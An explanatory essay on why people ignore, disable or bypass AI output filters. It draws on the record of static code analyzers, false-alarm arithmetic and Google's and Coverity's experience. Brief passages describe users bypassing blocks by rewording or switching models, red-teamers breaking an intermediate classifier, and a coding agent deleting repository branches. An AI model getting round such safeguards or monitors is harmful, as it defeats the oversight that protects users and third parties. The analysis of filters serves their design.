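# Why safety filters on AI outputs get ignored, switched off or bypassed by users

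## Output filters, static analyzers and the arithmetic of false alarms

An output filter is a separate check on what an AI model produces or is about to do. When it flags something, it can warn the user, ask for approval, block the output or hand the request to another model. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and coding agents use filters to catch weapons instructions, sexual images, abusive language and commands that would delete a user's files. Filters miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. People who keep getting false alarms click past the warning, turn the filter off, reword the request or take it to another model.

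Programmers have used a similar tool, the static analyzer, for more than two decades. It reads source code without running it and warns of likely faults. Like output filters, it is often wrong, and software companies have published a good deal about what their developers did with the warnings. The older record is a sensible place to start because the evidence on output filters is newer and more limited. Both tools search a large amount of material for rare problems, so the same arithmetic applies to both. But they differ in who benefits from a correct flag, which limits how much the programmers' experience can tell us about output filters.

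### How a static analyzer works

Many programming rules leave a visible trace in the code, so a program can check them by reading. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe how they built and sold the analyzer of the company Coverity. One of their examples is the rule that a program must release every lock it acquires (a lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). The analyzer looks for the operation that takes the lock, follows the paths the program could take from there, and reports any path on which the release never comes. Another example is this fragment in the language C:

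```
free(foo);
foo->bar = ...;
```

The first line frees a block of memory, and the second writes to it anyway. By then another part of the program may be using that memory, so the write can corrupt data or crash the program, perhaps only once in a thousand runs. An analyzer can detect the bug before any crash because the program uses a pointer after freeing it. When Coverity's staff showed this warning to a developer at a prospective customer, the developer replied that the code was fine because nothing allocated memory between the two lines. The developer counted a correct warning as a mistake, which complicates measuring how often analyzers are wrong.

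Analyzers also produce real false alarms, which flag harmless or correct code. For most faults of practical interest, no program can decide in every case whether another program contains them, so an analyzer has to approximate. A cautious approximation produces warnings about paths that the program can never take, while a less cautious one misses faults. At the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005), Yichen Xie and colleagues at Stanford University described the design problem as a trade-off among missed faults, computing time, and the time users spend on the tool, including time lost to spurious warnings. Coverity's engineers accepted some missed faults and let the analyzer skip constructs that set off many false alarms, and in extreme cases whole files.

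### How an output filter works

The simplest output filter is a word list, which flags any text that contains a forbidden string. Word lists take little compute and are predictable, but they don't account for context, and the same word can occur in a threat, a news report and a question to a doctor.

A classifier is a model trained to sort content into classes, here allowed and not allowed. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built one for Polish by further training a small language model on about 26,000 labelled texts. It scores each text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and flags the text in any category where the score passes a threshold. Profanity aimed at nobody should count as vulgar but not hateful, and a list of swear words cannot make that distinction. The developers choose the threshold, and lowering it catches more harmful text but also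 flags more harmless text.

Some newer filters examine more than the text of an answer. The filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) classifies a prompt by its trajectory through the layers of the language model that processes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that evaluates each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power. For coding agents, which run commands on the user's machine, the filter checks actions before they happen.

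### What the user can do about a flag

The choices a filter leaves users are a better guide to their behaviour than how the filter works, and quite different filters can leave them the same choices. Some filters are only advisory. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes reminders to take a break during long sessions, which users can dismiss. Most static analyzer warnings are also advisory.

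An approval prompt goes further and holds the action until the user answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automatic classifier replaced those prompts as the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. Other filters are settings. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes one that, when on, makes the chatbot more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges and sexual or violent roleplay.

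Users cannot switch off an enforced block, such as the Anthropic classifiers that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A softer version, the fallback, sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI does something similar when it moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

Users can get past these filters in three ways. They can ignore a flag, carrying on without weighing it. They can suppress it, using a comment in the code, a changed setting or a standing permission to stop the checker from raising it again. If they cannot switch off a block, they can bypass it by rewording the request or using another model.

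If people take the easiest way past a flag they don't think is worth their time, they will ignore advice, switch off settings and bypass enforced blocks. Approval prompts should lead some users to approve without reading and others to grant a permission that ends the prompts. This prediction would be wrong if developers kept reading a noisy analyzer's warnings, users left an irritating setting on, or people dropped a request after a block.

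### Precision from three other numbers

Four quantities describe how a filter performs. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of harmful or faulty items that get flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that get flagged. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are harmful or faulty. None of them is enough alone. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judgments on reasoning models, warns that a filter can score high on precision by flagging only a small part of unsafe content.

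Precision follows from the other three. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false alarm rate f, and suppose the filter checks N items. Of these, N × b are harmful, and the filter flags N × b × r of them correctly. The remaining N × (1 − b) are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of them by mistake. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

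If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a million outputs include 1,000 harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 900 of those 1,000, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs. Of its 10,890 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 8%. The table shows what happens when one of the three inputs changes.

| Change to the example | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
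|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even perfect recall would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. For 90% of flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

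The inputs to the example are realistic. The filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* had an average false-alarm rate below 1.5% across seven sets of harmless prompts. The rate was zero on programming tasks and school mathematics problems, but between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the underlying model, on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. As for base rates, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the filter in the example would have a precision of about 4% for suicidal messages and 0.9% for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

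The best production systems have far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. Its false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%. Most of its flags could still be wrong, because requests for help with mass-casualty weapons are presumably very rare. If 1 request in 100,000 were of that kind, a million requests would include 10 of them and produce 500 flags, so at least 98% of the flags would be wrong.

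In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computers for break-ins. He assumed a small site that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to an attack. Even if the detector never misses an attack, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two alarms in three are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does, and he expected low precision to "teach" the person on duty to ignore every alarm. He had no experiments on computer security, so he relied on evidence from power stations, paper mills and ships, where he judged that most operators would have lost all faith in a device once half its alarms were false.

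Test results can hide this because a test set has its own base rate. For the Polish classifier, Górski and colleagues used a set of 520 prompts, 97% of which concern crime. They point out that on the test portion of this set, a program that flags crime on every input and does nothing else scores 0.910 out of 1 on a common measure that combines precision and recall. When they fitted the classifier's thresholds on the set, it also flagged crime on every safe text. They had to refit the thresholds on data with enough harmless text, and the usable version caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

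### Why precision falls as the checked thing improves

Making a model safer can make its output filter less precise, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose a company trains its model to produce a tenth as many harmful outputs, or gets the same result by training-data filtering, which removes unwanted material before the model can learn from it. Users are safer, but the unchanged filter's precision drops from about 8% to 0.9%. The total number of flags hardly moves, from 10,890 to 10,089 per million outputs, so users see about as many interruptions as before, and almost all of them are now false alarms. The calculation assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. If the training also removes harmless outputs that resemble harmful ones, the false alarm rate will fall a little, but it need not fall tenfold.

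*False positives over time* (Chou, 2005), a one-page paper by a cofounder of Coverity, describes the same effect in code. Developers fix the real faults that an analyzer reports and leave the false alarms. In an invented example, an analyzer reports 100 problems, 70 of them real. After developers fix 60 of the real ones, the next run reports 40 problems, of which 10 are real. Precision has fallen from 70% to 25% only because the developers fixed real faults.

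Axelsson feared a similar drift in intrusion detection because faster computers write more log records, while the number of attacks does not grow at the same pace, so the base rate of attacks falls.

Chou listed several ways a development team can deal with false alarms: mark them with comments in the code, override the analyzer's assumptions, rewrite correct code until the warning disappears, rank the warnings, mark the false ones in the tool's own records, or switch off the check or the whole tool. Several of these suppress warnings, which has a legitimate use in code because a false alarm that someone has already examined need not come back. But suppression also burdens the user. According to Chou's contribution to the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools*, Coverity's customers would not add comments marking false alarms until the analyzer had proved efficient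 at finding bugs, and they usually refused to rewrite code to remove a warning. They very much disliked seeing old false alarms return.

False alarms are harder to remedy in output filters than in static analyzers. A developer can permanently dismiss a false warning about a particular line of code, but a chatbot writes new text with each answer, so dismissing one false alarm doesn't prevent the next. To stop a recurring mistake, a user usually has to switch off a whole category of flags, including the correct ones.

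### When a flag is worth checking

Someone who sees a flag has to decide whether to look into it. Looking costs time and concentration. If the flag is right, looking avoids a loss. So the flag is worth checking only if

precision × loss avoided > cost of checking

If checking a flag takes one minute, then at 8% precision checking is worthwhile only if a correct flag saves more than about 12 minutes. At 0.9% precision, a correct flag has to save more than about 112 minutes, and at 90% it has to save little more than one.

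Users form an impression of a tool's precision from the flags they have seen, without calculating it. David Cok of Eastman Kodak said at the 2005 workshop that users have to assess every report, can get the assessment wrong, and see less benefit in the tool as a whole when too many reports turn out to be useless.

The loss in the formula is the loss felt by the person deciding. Several times, Bessey and colleagues showed a customer an ugly memory fault in important code, and were told that the program would crash and somebody would phone. The warning was right, but the customer saw the fault as somebody else's problem. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the company tolerates more false alarms in checks for security and privacy faults than in checks for crashes, as one would expect where a single missed fault can do great damage. The paper explains this difference by severity,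 which is equivalent to the loss in the formula.

A user who sensibly checks only the flags worth checking can still end up unprotected. If precision is low and the flags all look alike, none is worth checking, so the user ignores the correct flags along with the false ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the operator's version of this problem, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

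A user who can turn a filter off in the settings decides once about all future flags, so turning it off is worthwhile as soon as the expected annoyance exceeds the trouble of finding the switch. A user stopped by an enforced block has nothing to check, and instead weighs the value of the output against the effort of getting it some other way. The filter's precision does not affect this decision, except perhaps by causing resentment.

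### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Figures from the two fields are hard to compare because both use the phrase "false positive rate" but often mean different things by it. In AI papers it normally means the false alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, defines it as the fraction of benign actions that the classifier blocks, and gives 0.4% for the full system. Writers on static analysis often mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Bessey and colleagues use this second meaning when they say they aim for less than 20% false positives.

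The gap between the two is large. Put a false alarm rate of 0.4% into the worked example, with its base rate of 1 in 1,000 and its recall of 90%. The filter raises 900 right flags and 3,996 wrong ones, so 82% of its flags are wrong. Anyone who set 0.4% beside Coverity's 20% would conclude that the filter was fifty times better. By Coverity's own measure it would be four times worse. (The base rate here is an assumption, and with a higher one the filter would look better.)

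The analyzer writers use the term this way because a program, unlike a collection of chatbot answers, has no definite number of harmless items. One could count its lines, its functions or the paths through it, and each count would give a different false alarm rate. Warnings can be counted, but judging them is laborious. Facebook's engineers make no claims about their true rates, because people would have to assess every report while the code kept changing, and nobody knows how many faults the analyzer missed. *Testing Static Analysis Tools*, which covers tools that look for one common memory fault, found that most earlier evaluations had not measured both detection and false alarms.

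*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an effective false positive as a warning after which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the warning was correct. Coverity's warning about freed memory would count as one if the developer left the code alone, but a mistaken warning that led someone to tidy up the code would not. Google allows an effective false positive rate of up to 10% in the checks it shows during code review. A related measure, the fix rate, is the share of reported problems that developers fix. Both measures are useful for studying behaviour because they describe what people did, but a low fix rate could result from either a bad analyzer or indifferent developers.

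### Where the comparison may fail

A developer benefits from a correct warning because it identifies a fault in code that the developer, or at least the employer, wants to work. Some output filters benefit the user in the same way. In an incident that Anthropic recorded internally, Claude Code misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and the user would have been glad of a block. Misuse filters, however, protect third parties. Someone who asks for help with a weapon is worse off with every correct flag, so the loss avoided in the decision rule is zero or negative, and better precision cannot win that person over. It can still win over the many harmless users who encounter the filter only through its mistakes. The experience with analyzers should therefore carry over best to filters that protect the user and to the harmless majority of people who encounter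 misuse filters.

Some users are adversaries who study a misuse filter and adapt to it, so its recall on last month's attacks may not hold next month. Code does not adapt to escape a static analyzer, though developers sometimes rewrite it until a warning goes away. Cunningham and colleagues tested resistance to such attacks with red-teamers, people who try to break a system on its owner's behalf. In more than 1,700 hours, none of them found a method that reliably drew detailed answers to all the target questions from the final system. Experts working outside the bounty programme had managed it against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Adversaries also make the evidence on bypassing harder to interpret, because a reworded request looks much the same in a company's logs whether it comes from an attacker or from a chemistry student who met a false alarm.

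False alarms also help attackers. Axelsson cites security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for nothing.

Finally, a blocked user often cannot see what the filter flagged. An analyzer's report explains its warning. When Infer, Facebook's analyzer, found a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL, the report gave the file, the line and the variable, and traced the fault through 61 steps. Even with that much detail, developers misread warnings, and Bessey and colleagues found that people who do not understand a report ignore it or call it false. A chatbot may refuse without giving a reason. The user then cannot tell a right flag from a wrong one or learn how precise the filter is, and can only guess how to reword the request. Companies have some reason to withhold an explanation, since one precise enough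 to help the chemistry student would also help the attacker.

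## How many false alarms people accept: Coverity's customers and Microsoft's developers

Coverity's founders learned how many false alarms programmers would tolerate by trying to sell them a code analyzer. By December 2009, about 700 customers with more than a billion lines of code between them had licensed it. Bessey and colleagues report that false alarms easily caused problems once they exceeded 30% of warnings. People ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. The company aimed to stay below 20% for its stable checks, and it usually chose to reduce false alarms over finding more bugs.

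A limit of 30% false alarms corresponds to a precision of 70%, which is hard for an output filter to reach. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful and the filter catches 90% of them, it can flag no more than about 1 in 2,600 harmless outputs.

### First impressions and misunderstood bugs

Coverity usually sold its analyzer through a trial. A salesperson and an engineer went to the customer's site, ran the tool on code they had never seen, often millions of lines, and presented the results a few hours later. They had no time to pick out the good warnings. If the first three or so were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool. If false alarms were scattered at random, an analyzer whose warnings were 30% false would start with three false alarms in about 3% of trials, and one whose warnings were 80% false would do so in about half. But a single coding habit that the analyzer handles incorrectly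 can set off many false alarms together, so trials probably start with three false alarms more often than these estimates.

A silly false alarm did more harm than an understandable one. An expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's company, and the champion usually has at least one enemy there who could use a ridiculous warning to mock the champion.

Customers also rejected correct warnings. In one trial the analyzer flagged code that wrote one position past the end of an array, which can corrupt whatever is stored there. The programmer insisted that the C standard allowed it and, after a heated argument, proposed to agree to disagree. Another dismissed a warning that the body of a loop could never run, saying that a loop always runs at least once. Coverity's staff found that arguing with such programmers lost them sales. They preferred to invite as many of the customer's programmers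 as possible to the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the bug.

Bessey and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people who distrust the tool label complicated bugs as false alarms, and each label lowers their trust further. The cycle could start even when the warnings were correct, because users called anything they didn't understand a false alarm. The founders had at first expected better technology to eliminate the problem, but this changed their minds.

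It also changed the product. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. These errors were not too difficult to find, but many users had trouble understanding explanations of them. Because users don't have to understand a warning they never see, the company used its most sophisticated analysis to remove false alarms instead.

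The 30% figure is a vendor's impression, and the article gives no counts to support it. Bessey and colleagues warn against drawing lessons from a single data point. They also saw customers under unusual conditions, when the customers were deciding on the spot whether to buy.

### Which warnings Linux developers looked at

Guo and Engler (2009) provide better evidence on behaviour. They studied how developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, responded to Coverity's warnings. Engler also co-wrote the Coverity article, so the two sources are not fully independent. They collected 2,125 warnings from scans between February 2006 and December 2007. A developer who looked into a warning marked it in a database as a true bug, a false positive or unsure. The 26 developers who did this were not required to.

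The type of check was the strongest predictor of whether developers examined a warning, ahead of the file's age, its size and its part of the kernel. Developers favoured checks for severe faults, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and skipped warnings that required reading a lot of code. They also tended to avoid checks with many false alarms. Across the dozen or so types, the rank correlation between the share of warnings marked false and the share examined was −0.49, and the three types with the most false alarms were the three that developers examined least.

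That correlation does not prove that false alarms drove developers away. Developers decided which warnings were false, so a confusing check could both collect more "false" labels and discourage them from looking at its warnings. The changes over time are more persuasive. For the two warning types with the most false alarms, developers looked at 72% of warnings in the first scan and substantially fewer in later scans. After marking warnings in a file as false, they looked at 56% of that file's warnings in the next scan, compared with 67% after marking them as true bugs.

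Despite the 11-point drop, developers had not abandoned the tool. They looked at an even smaller share of warnings, 50%, in files where they had ignored all the previous ones. Guo and Engler's explanation is that examining a warning, even a false alarm, shows that somebody cares about the file.

Later work on Coverity's open-source users suggests that developers can tolerate many warnings they don't act on. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (2019) covers Linux, Firefox and three other projects that had each used the analyzer for at least five years. Depending on the project, developers fixed between 27.4% and 49.5% of the warnings by changing the code, with a median of 36.7%. At least half the warnings in every project therefore led to no fix, far more than the 10% that Google accepts by a similar measure. Some of the unfixed warnings were surely correct but unimportant.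 These projects had all kept the tool, so the study provides no evidence about teams that gave up on it.

### What Microsoft's developers said they would accept

In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked Microsoft developers for the largest share of false alarms they would tolerate among warnings. They tested their questions in interviews with five developers and a trial survey of 100, then invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take part. The 375 who replied had a median of nine years' experience.

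| False alarms among the warnings | Precision | Developers who would accept this |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 15% | 85% | 47% |
| 20% | 80% | 24% |

Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for a false-alarm rate of no more than 15–20%, and note that this matches Coverity's target. But by their own figures, a 15% rate would be higher than most developers said they wanted, and a 20% rate would be too high for three-quarters of them. The advice looks like a compromise between what developers want and what analyzers can achieve.

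The developers were less strict about false alarms when reducing them meant a slower analyzer or more missed bugs. Given a choice between a slower analyzer with fewer false alarms and a faster, less accurate one, 57% chose the slower one. They split almost evenly when the choice involved missed bugs. To get fewer false alarms, 49.3% would miss some real issues, while 50.7% would accept more false alarms to catch more real issues, a difference of about five answers among 375 people. Christakis and Bird also asked when developers would be most willing to put up with false alarms, and 55% chose cases where a false alarm is easy to recognise over cases where the code is critical. The effort of dismissing a warning evidently matters to people, as well as how often they have to do it.

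To get better results from the analysis, 79% of the developers said they would add at least one kind of formal statement to their code about what it should do.

Christakis and Bird conclude that developers care much more about false alarms than about missed bugs, because false alarms ranked third among 15 complaints and missed issues ranked second to last. The even split on the direct question suggests that missed bugs may rank low as a complaint even among developers who consider them the more serious failure. Developers see every false alarm, but a missed bug turns up later, if at all, and they seldom blame the analyzer for it.

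Developers ranked two complaints above false alarms: the wrong checks were on by default, and the warnings were badly worded. Both problems can make a correct warning useless. False alarms were also not among the main reasons developers gave for abandoning an analyzer. Only 9% had stopped using one, mostly because their team's policy changed, they moved to another team or company, or no tool suited their needs, often because of their programming language. A milder response was to suppress warnings, which 46% of all respondents said they did.

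Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) heard similar complaints when they interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* Sixteen were professionals at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. Fourteen of the 20 complained about the tools' output, including the number of warnings and false alarms. Nineteen said that many tools don't adequately explain what the problem is, why it matters or what to do about it. One developer said he tended to ignore some tools' warnings because the information was not useful.

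Some interviewees thought that false alarms and long lists of warnings would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better, which fits Coverity's experience. A clear message makes a false alarm quick to dismiss and a true bug harder to mistake for one, so developers could react quite differently to two analyzers with the same precision. However, all 20 interviewees had used static analyzers, and the sample is too small for the counts to show much about developers in general.

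### Security practitioners who would rather have the false alarms

For *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 practitioners who deal with security analyzers, which look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Nearly all said they would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a vulnerability, which is almost the opposite of the usual advice. An engineer working on automobile sensors, where one bug could cost millions, did not mind ten false alarms. A developer in healthcare would accept five to prevent one miss, meaning 83% of alerts would be false. Most would accept a share well above the 20% ceiling that Ami and colleagues found in earlier literature.

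Participants did have limits on how many false alarms they would accept. The developer of a Java server said that 100 would be fine if the tool also found real problems, but had given up on security analyzers because every warning was false. Another participant had told a former employer that a tool with 80% false alarms was a waste of time. A developer in finance was still using a tool with the same share of false alarms, though disappointed by how few serious problems it found. That developer believed the company had chosen the tool to meet a regulatory requirement, so its continued use may not mean that the developer accepted the false alarms.

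At Tencent, the Chinese technology company, the share of false alarms is higher still, more than 90% according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). Developers nevertheless examine every warning by hand, and a second reviewer checks the ones they call false, because the company's code review requires it. A rule can evidently keep people checking at a precision that would have made a Coverity trial fail, though they may not check the fiftieth false alarm as carefully as the first.

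Several of the people Ami and colleagues interviewed also objected to letting developers decide what counts as a false alarm, as Google's measure of effective false positives does. One, who works on software for law enforcement, warned that a developer may dismiss a new vulnerability because it resembles something harmless from the past. Another said that junior developers don't understand the impact of a vulnerability. The Coverity trials support these objections, since programmers there rejected correct warnings with complete confidence. The developer's verdict is still the right measure for predicting whether people will keep using a tool, but it is a poor guide to whether the tool protects anyone. A company that removes checks because developers reject them may remove the ones its developers most need.

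The practitioners' conduct only loosely matched their stated priorities. Only one of the 20 had chosen an analyzer by systematically testing the candidates. Others went by popularity, ease of use, cost or what a predecessor had installed. One admitted that the team had once bypassed the security tests under extreme pressure to release. Most were not very worried about the misses they had called dangerous, because they expected manual review to catch them. Ami and colleagues recruited half the participants from an earlier survey and half through professional contacts, and do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

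### Why the tolerances differ

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different faults in mind. If each warning takes ten minutes to check and 80% are false, developers spend an average of 50 minutes for each real fault they find, so finding it has to save more time than that to be worthwhile. A vulnerability that could cost millions easily meets that test, but a lapse in coding style does not. Christakis and Bird asked for a single figure to cover every kind of fault, so a developer thinking of style rules and one thinking of security holes could give very different answers even if they agreed on how many false alarms to accept for each.

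By the same arithmetic, a correct warning at Coverity's 30% false-alarm rate needs to save only about 14 minutes to justify the checking, and catching most memory faults would save far more. The time spent checking can hardly explain why customers gave up. Either the people reading the warnings would not have to deal with the crash themselves, or they had stopped believing that 70% of the warnings were correct. The founders' stories of customers who were unconcerned by serious faults support the first explanation, and their account of true bugs being labelled false supports the second. In either case, designers of other tools can't assume that the same 30% limit applies to theirs.

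People who say how many false alarms they would accept may also not know how often their tools are wrong, because they seldom have measurements. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), which surveys 246 security analyzers, found only 43 papers that report precision and nine that report a false alarm rate. The tools may also have improved faster than their reputation. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a case study of one Java application, the researchers found fewer false alarms from security analyzers than they had expected, and they ask why developers so often see false alarms as a problem.

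In *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024) found complaints about false alarms in more than two-thirds of 89 papers on security analyzers, nearly twice as often as the next most common complaint, poor output. But they counted the papers that mention a problem and did not assess how serious it was. When Christakis and Bird had developers rank their complaints, poor messages ranked above false alarms.

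Umann and Porkoláb (2025), in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, reviewed six studies of developers published since 2013, including those by Johnson and colleagues and by Christakis and Bird. They conclude that false alarms and poor messages are leading causes of dissatisfaction, but that security users may be an exception to the usual preference for fewer false alarms. They base the exception on a 2024 survey of security analyzer users, in which those who changed their tool's settings switched checks on more often than off. This is weak evidence that security users tolerate false alarms, because the people most bothered by them may already have stopped using the tool. Interviews by Ami and colleagues, which are not among the six studies, also suggest that security users are an exception.

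None of this research varied precision alone. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) comes closest, with a small test in which twelve professional developers sorted warnings from an ordinary analyzer and from a new one that uses a language model to filter out false alarms. Average trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and time per warning fell from 42 to 29 seconds. But the new analyzer also found faults differently, so precision may not account for the whole improvement. To measure tolerance itself, researchers would have to give developers the same tool with the same messages, change only the number of false warnings, and record when they stop reading.

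## Google: three failed introductions of a bug finder and the rules that followed

Between 2006 and 2011, Google's engineers tried three times to introduce FindBugs to their colleagues and failed each time, even though they had years to persuade them, compared with the few hours Coverity's engineers had with a customer. Two academics, William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, wrote FindBugs to search compiled Java programs for patterns that usually indicate a bug. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) lists Coverity's tool among other analyzers that largely fell out of use at Google because of false alarms, trouble with the size of the codebase and a poor fit with the way developers worked.

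Google keeps nearly all its code in one shared repository, and a second developer has to review every change before it goes in. The engineers could therefore choose when in a developer's work a warning would appear, and they chose a different point each time they introduced the bug finder.

### Three attempts with FindBugs

In 2006, FindBugs began running nightly over Google's whole codebase, and engineers could see its warnings on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but engineers made little use of the dashboard. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the dashboard was outside developers' usual workflow, and telling new warnings from old ones was distracting. Running FindBugs by hand never became popular either. In 2014, only 35 developers did so, 20 of them just once.

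A small team called BugBot then went through each night's new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers took part in a company-wide week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings, or 42%. Of these, 44% (1,746) led to a bug report and 16% (640) to a fix, so at least 63% of the reports led to no fix. Sorting warnings by hand also took too much work to keep up at Google's scale.

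For the third attempt, FindBugs ran whenever a developer sent a change for review, and posted its warnings as comments in the review. Developers could suppress false alarms and hide low-confidence warnings. The system was meant to show only new warnings, but it sometimes labelled old ones as new. It also fell behind, so some results arrived late or out of date. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool. Developers had lost confidence in the warnings because of the false alarms, and because each developer had their own settings, two people looking at the same change could see different warnings.

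The third attempt probably put the warnings in the right place, since Google's later, successful system also posts comments during code review. It failed because of which warnings it showed, and because each developer could adjust them privately.

### Why correct warnings went unfixed

The engineers in the 2009 review week fixed few of the bugs, even though they had set time aside for the warnings and thought many of them worth a bug report. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* concludes that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

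FindBugs was checking code that had already passed tests and review, and much of it was running without visible problems. Bugs that do obvious damage are usually caught before that point, so the ones an analyzer finds in finished code tend to be mild. Google's engineers call this the survivor effect. Fixing old code is also risky. Google's book chapter on static analysis gives the example of a warning about dead code, which is code that nothing calls. A developer who responds to the warning by adding a call may cause untested code to run in a working product.

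A later survey about Error Prone supports this explanation. Error Prone is a set of Java checks that Google built into the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The survey compared developers who had recently run into an Error Prone error while compiling with developers who had received a proposed fix for the same problem in code already checked in to the repository. Respondents considered 74% of the problems flagged at compile time to be real and 6% to be critical. For problems in checked-in code, the figures were 21% and 0%.

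These figures don't show that a developer would judge the same bug differently at another time. If the survivor effect applies, the bugs in checked-in code really were milder. The people who answered also differed, since one group had just written the code and the other may not have looked at it for years. Facebook's engineers had a cleaner comparison because they showed developers the same warnings at two points in time.

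### Measuring what developers do

Google counts any warning that led to no positive action as an effective false positive. By that definition, 84% of the warnings reviewed in 2009 would qualify, although many of them were correct.

The definition also means that a mistaken warning may not count as a false positive. One of Google's Java checks flags calls to `contains` on a hash table, a structure that stores values under keys. The method looks for a value, but programmers often use it when they mean to look for a key. If a developer did mean to look for a value, the code is correct and the warning is mistaken. But if the developer then switches to the clearer name `containsValue`, Google doesn't count the warning as a false positive, because the code is now easier to read.

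Sadowski and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a checker relies on notes that developers add to the code, for instance to record which lock protects which data. When such a checker reports a problem, either the code has a bug or a note is missing. Researchers usually count both kinds of report as correct, since the tool needs the missing note to check the code. Some developers count the second kind as a false alarm, because their code was fine.

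Google's engineers side with the developers on such questions because the developers decide whether to keep reading the warnings. A developer who believes a tool is wrong will ignore it even if the tool is right. The definition also makes the tool's author responsible for unclear wording. Misread messages accounted for 75% of the complaints developers filed about one analyzer, and its team responded by rewording the messages or linking to further explanation.

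The best-known case involves an Error Prone check from 2014. Many programming languages have a function called `printf`, which inserts values into a text at placeholders, such as `%d` for a whole number or `%s` for a piece of text. A similar function in Guava, Google's library of Java code, accepts only `%s`. The check warned developers when they passed this function more values than the text had valid placeholders. A developer who wrote one `%d` and passed one number would get the warning, count one placeholder and one value, and conclude that the warning was wrong.

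About once a week a developer complained that the check was wrong, but every time the developer had used a placeholder that the function didn't accept. The team added to the message that the function accepts only `%s`, and the complaints stopped.

The example is a good reason to take mistaken complaints seriously, but it also shows the limits of counting them. The engineers found the remedy by reading the complaints and working out who was right. If they had only counted the unhappy developers, they might have switched off a correct check. The security practitioners whom Ami and colleagues interviewed objected to letting developers define a false alarm because they feared this outcome.

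The measure also works only if the person who sees the flag wants the fault found, which isn't true of someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon. If a company tuned its misuse filter to reduce effective false positives, it would partly be tuning the filter to suit the people it is meant to stop.

### How precise a check must be, and where it may appear

After FindBugs, Google's engineers made the more reliable warnings more forceful. To do this, they built Tricorder, a platform that runs analyzers on each proposed change and posts the results in code review. The most reliable checks go into the compiler instead.

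| How the check reaches developers | Effective false positives allowed | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Error that stops the build | None | No |
| Comment in code review | Up to 10% | Yes, but the reviewer can see it |
| Optional check | No fixed limit | The project decides whether to run it |

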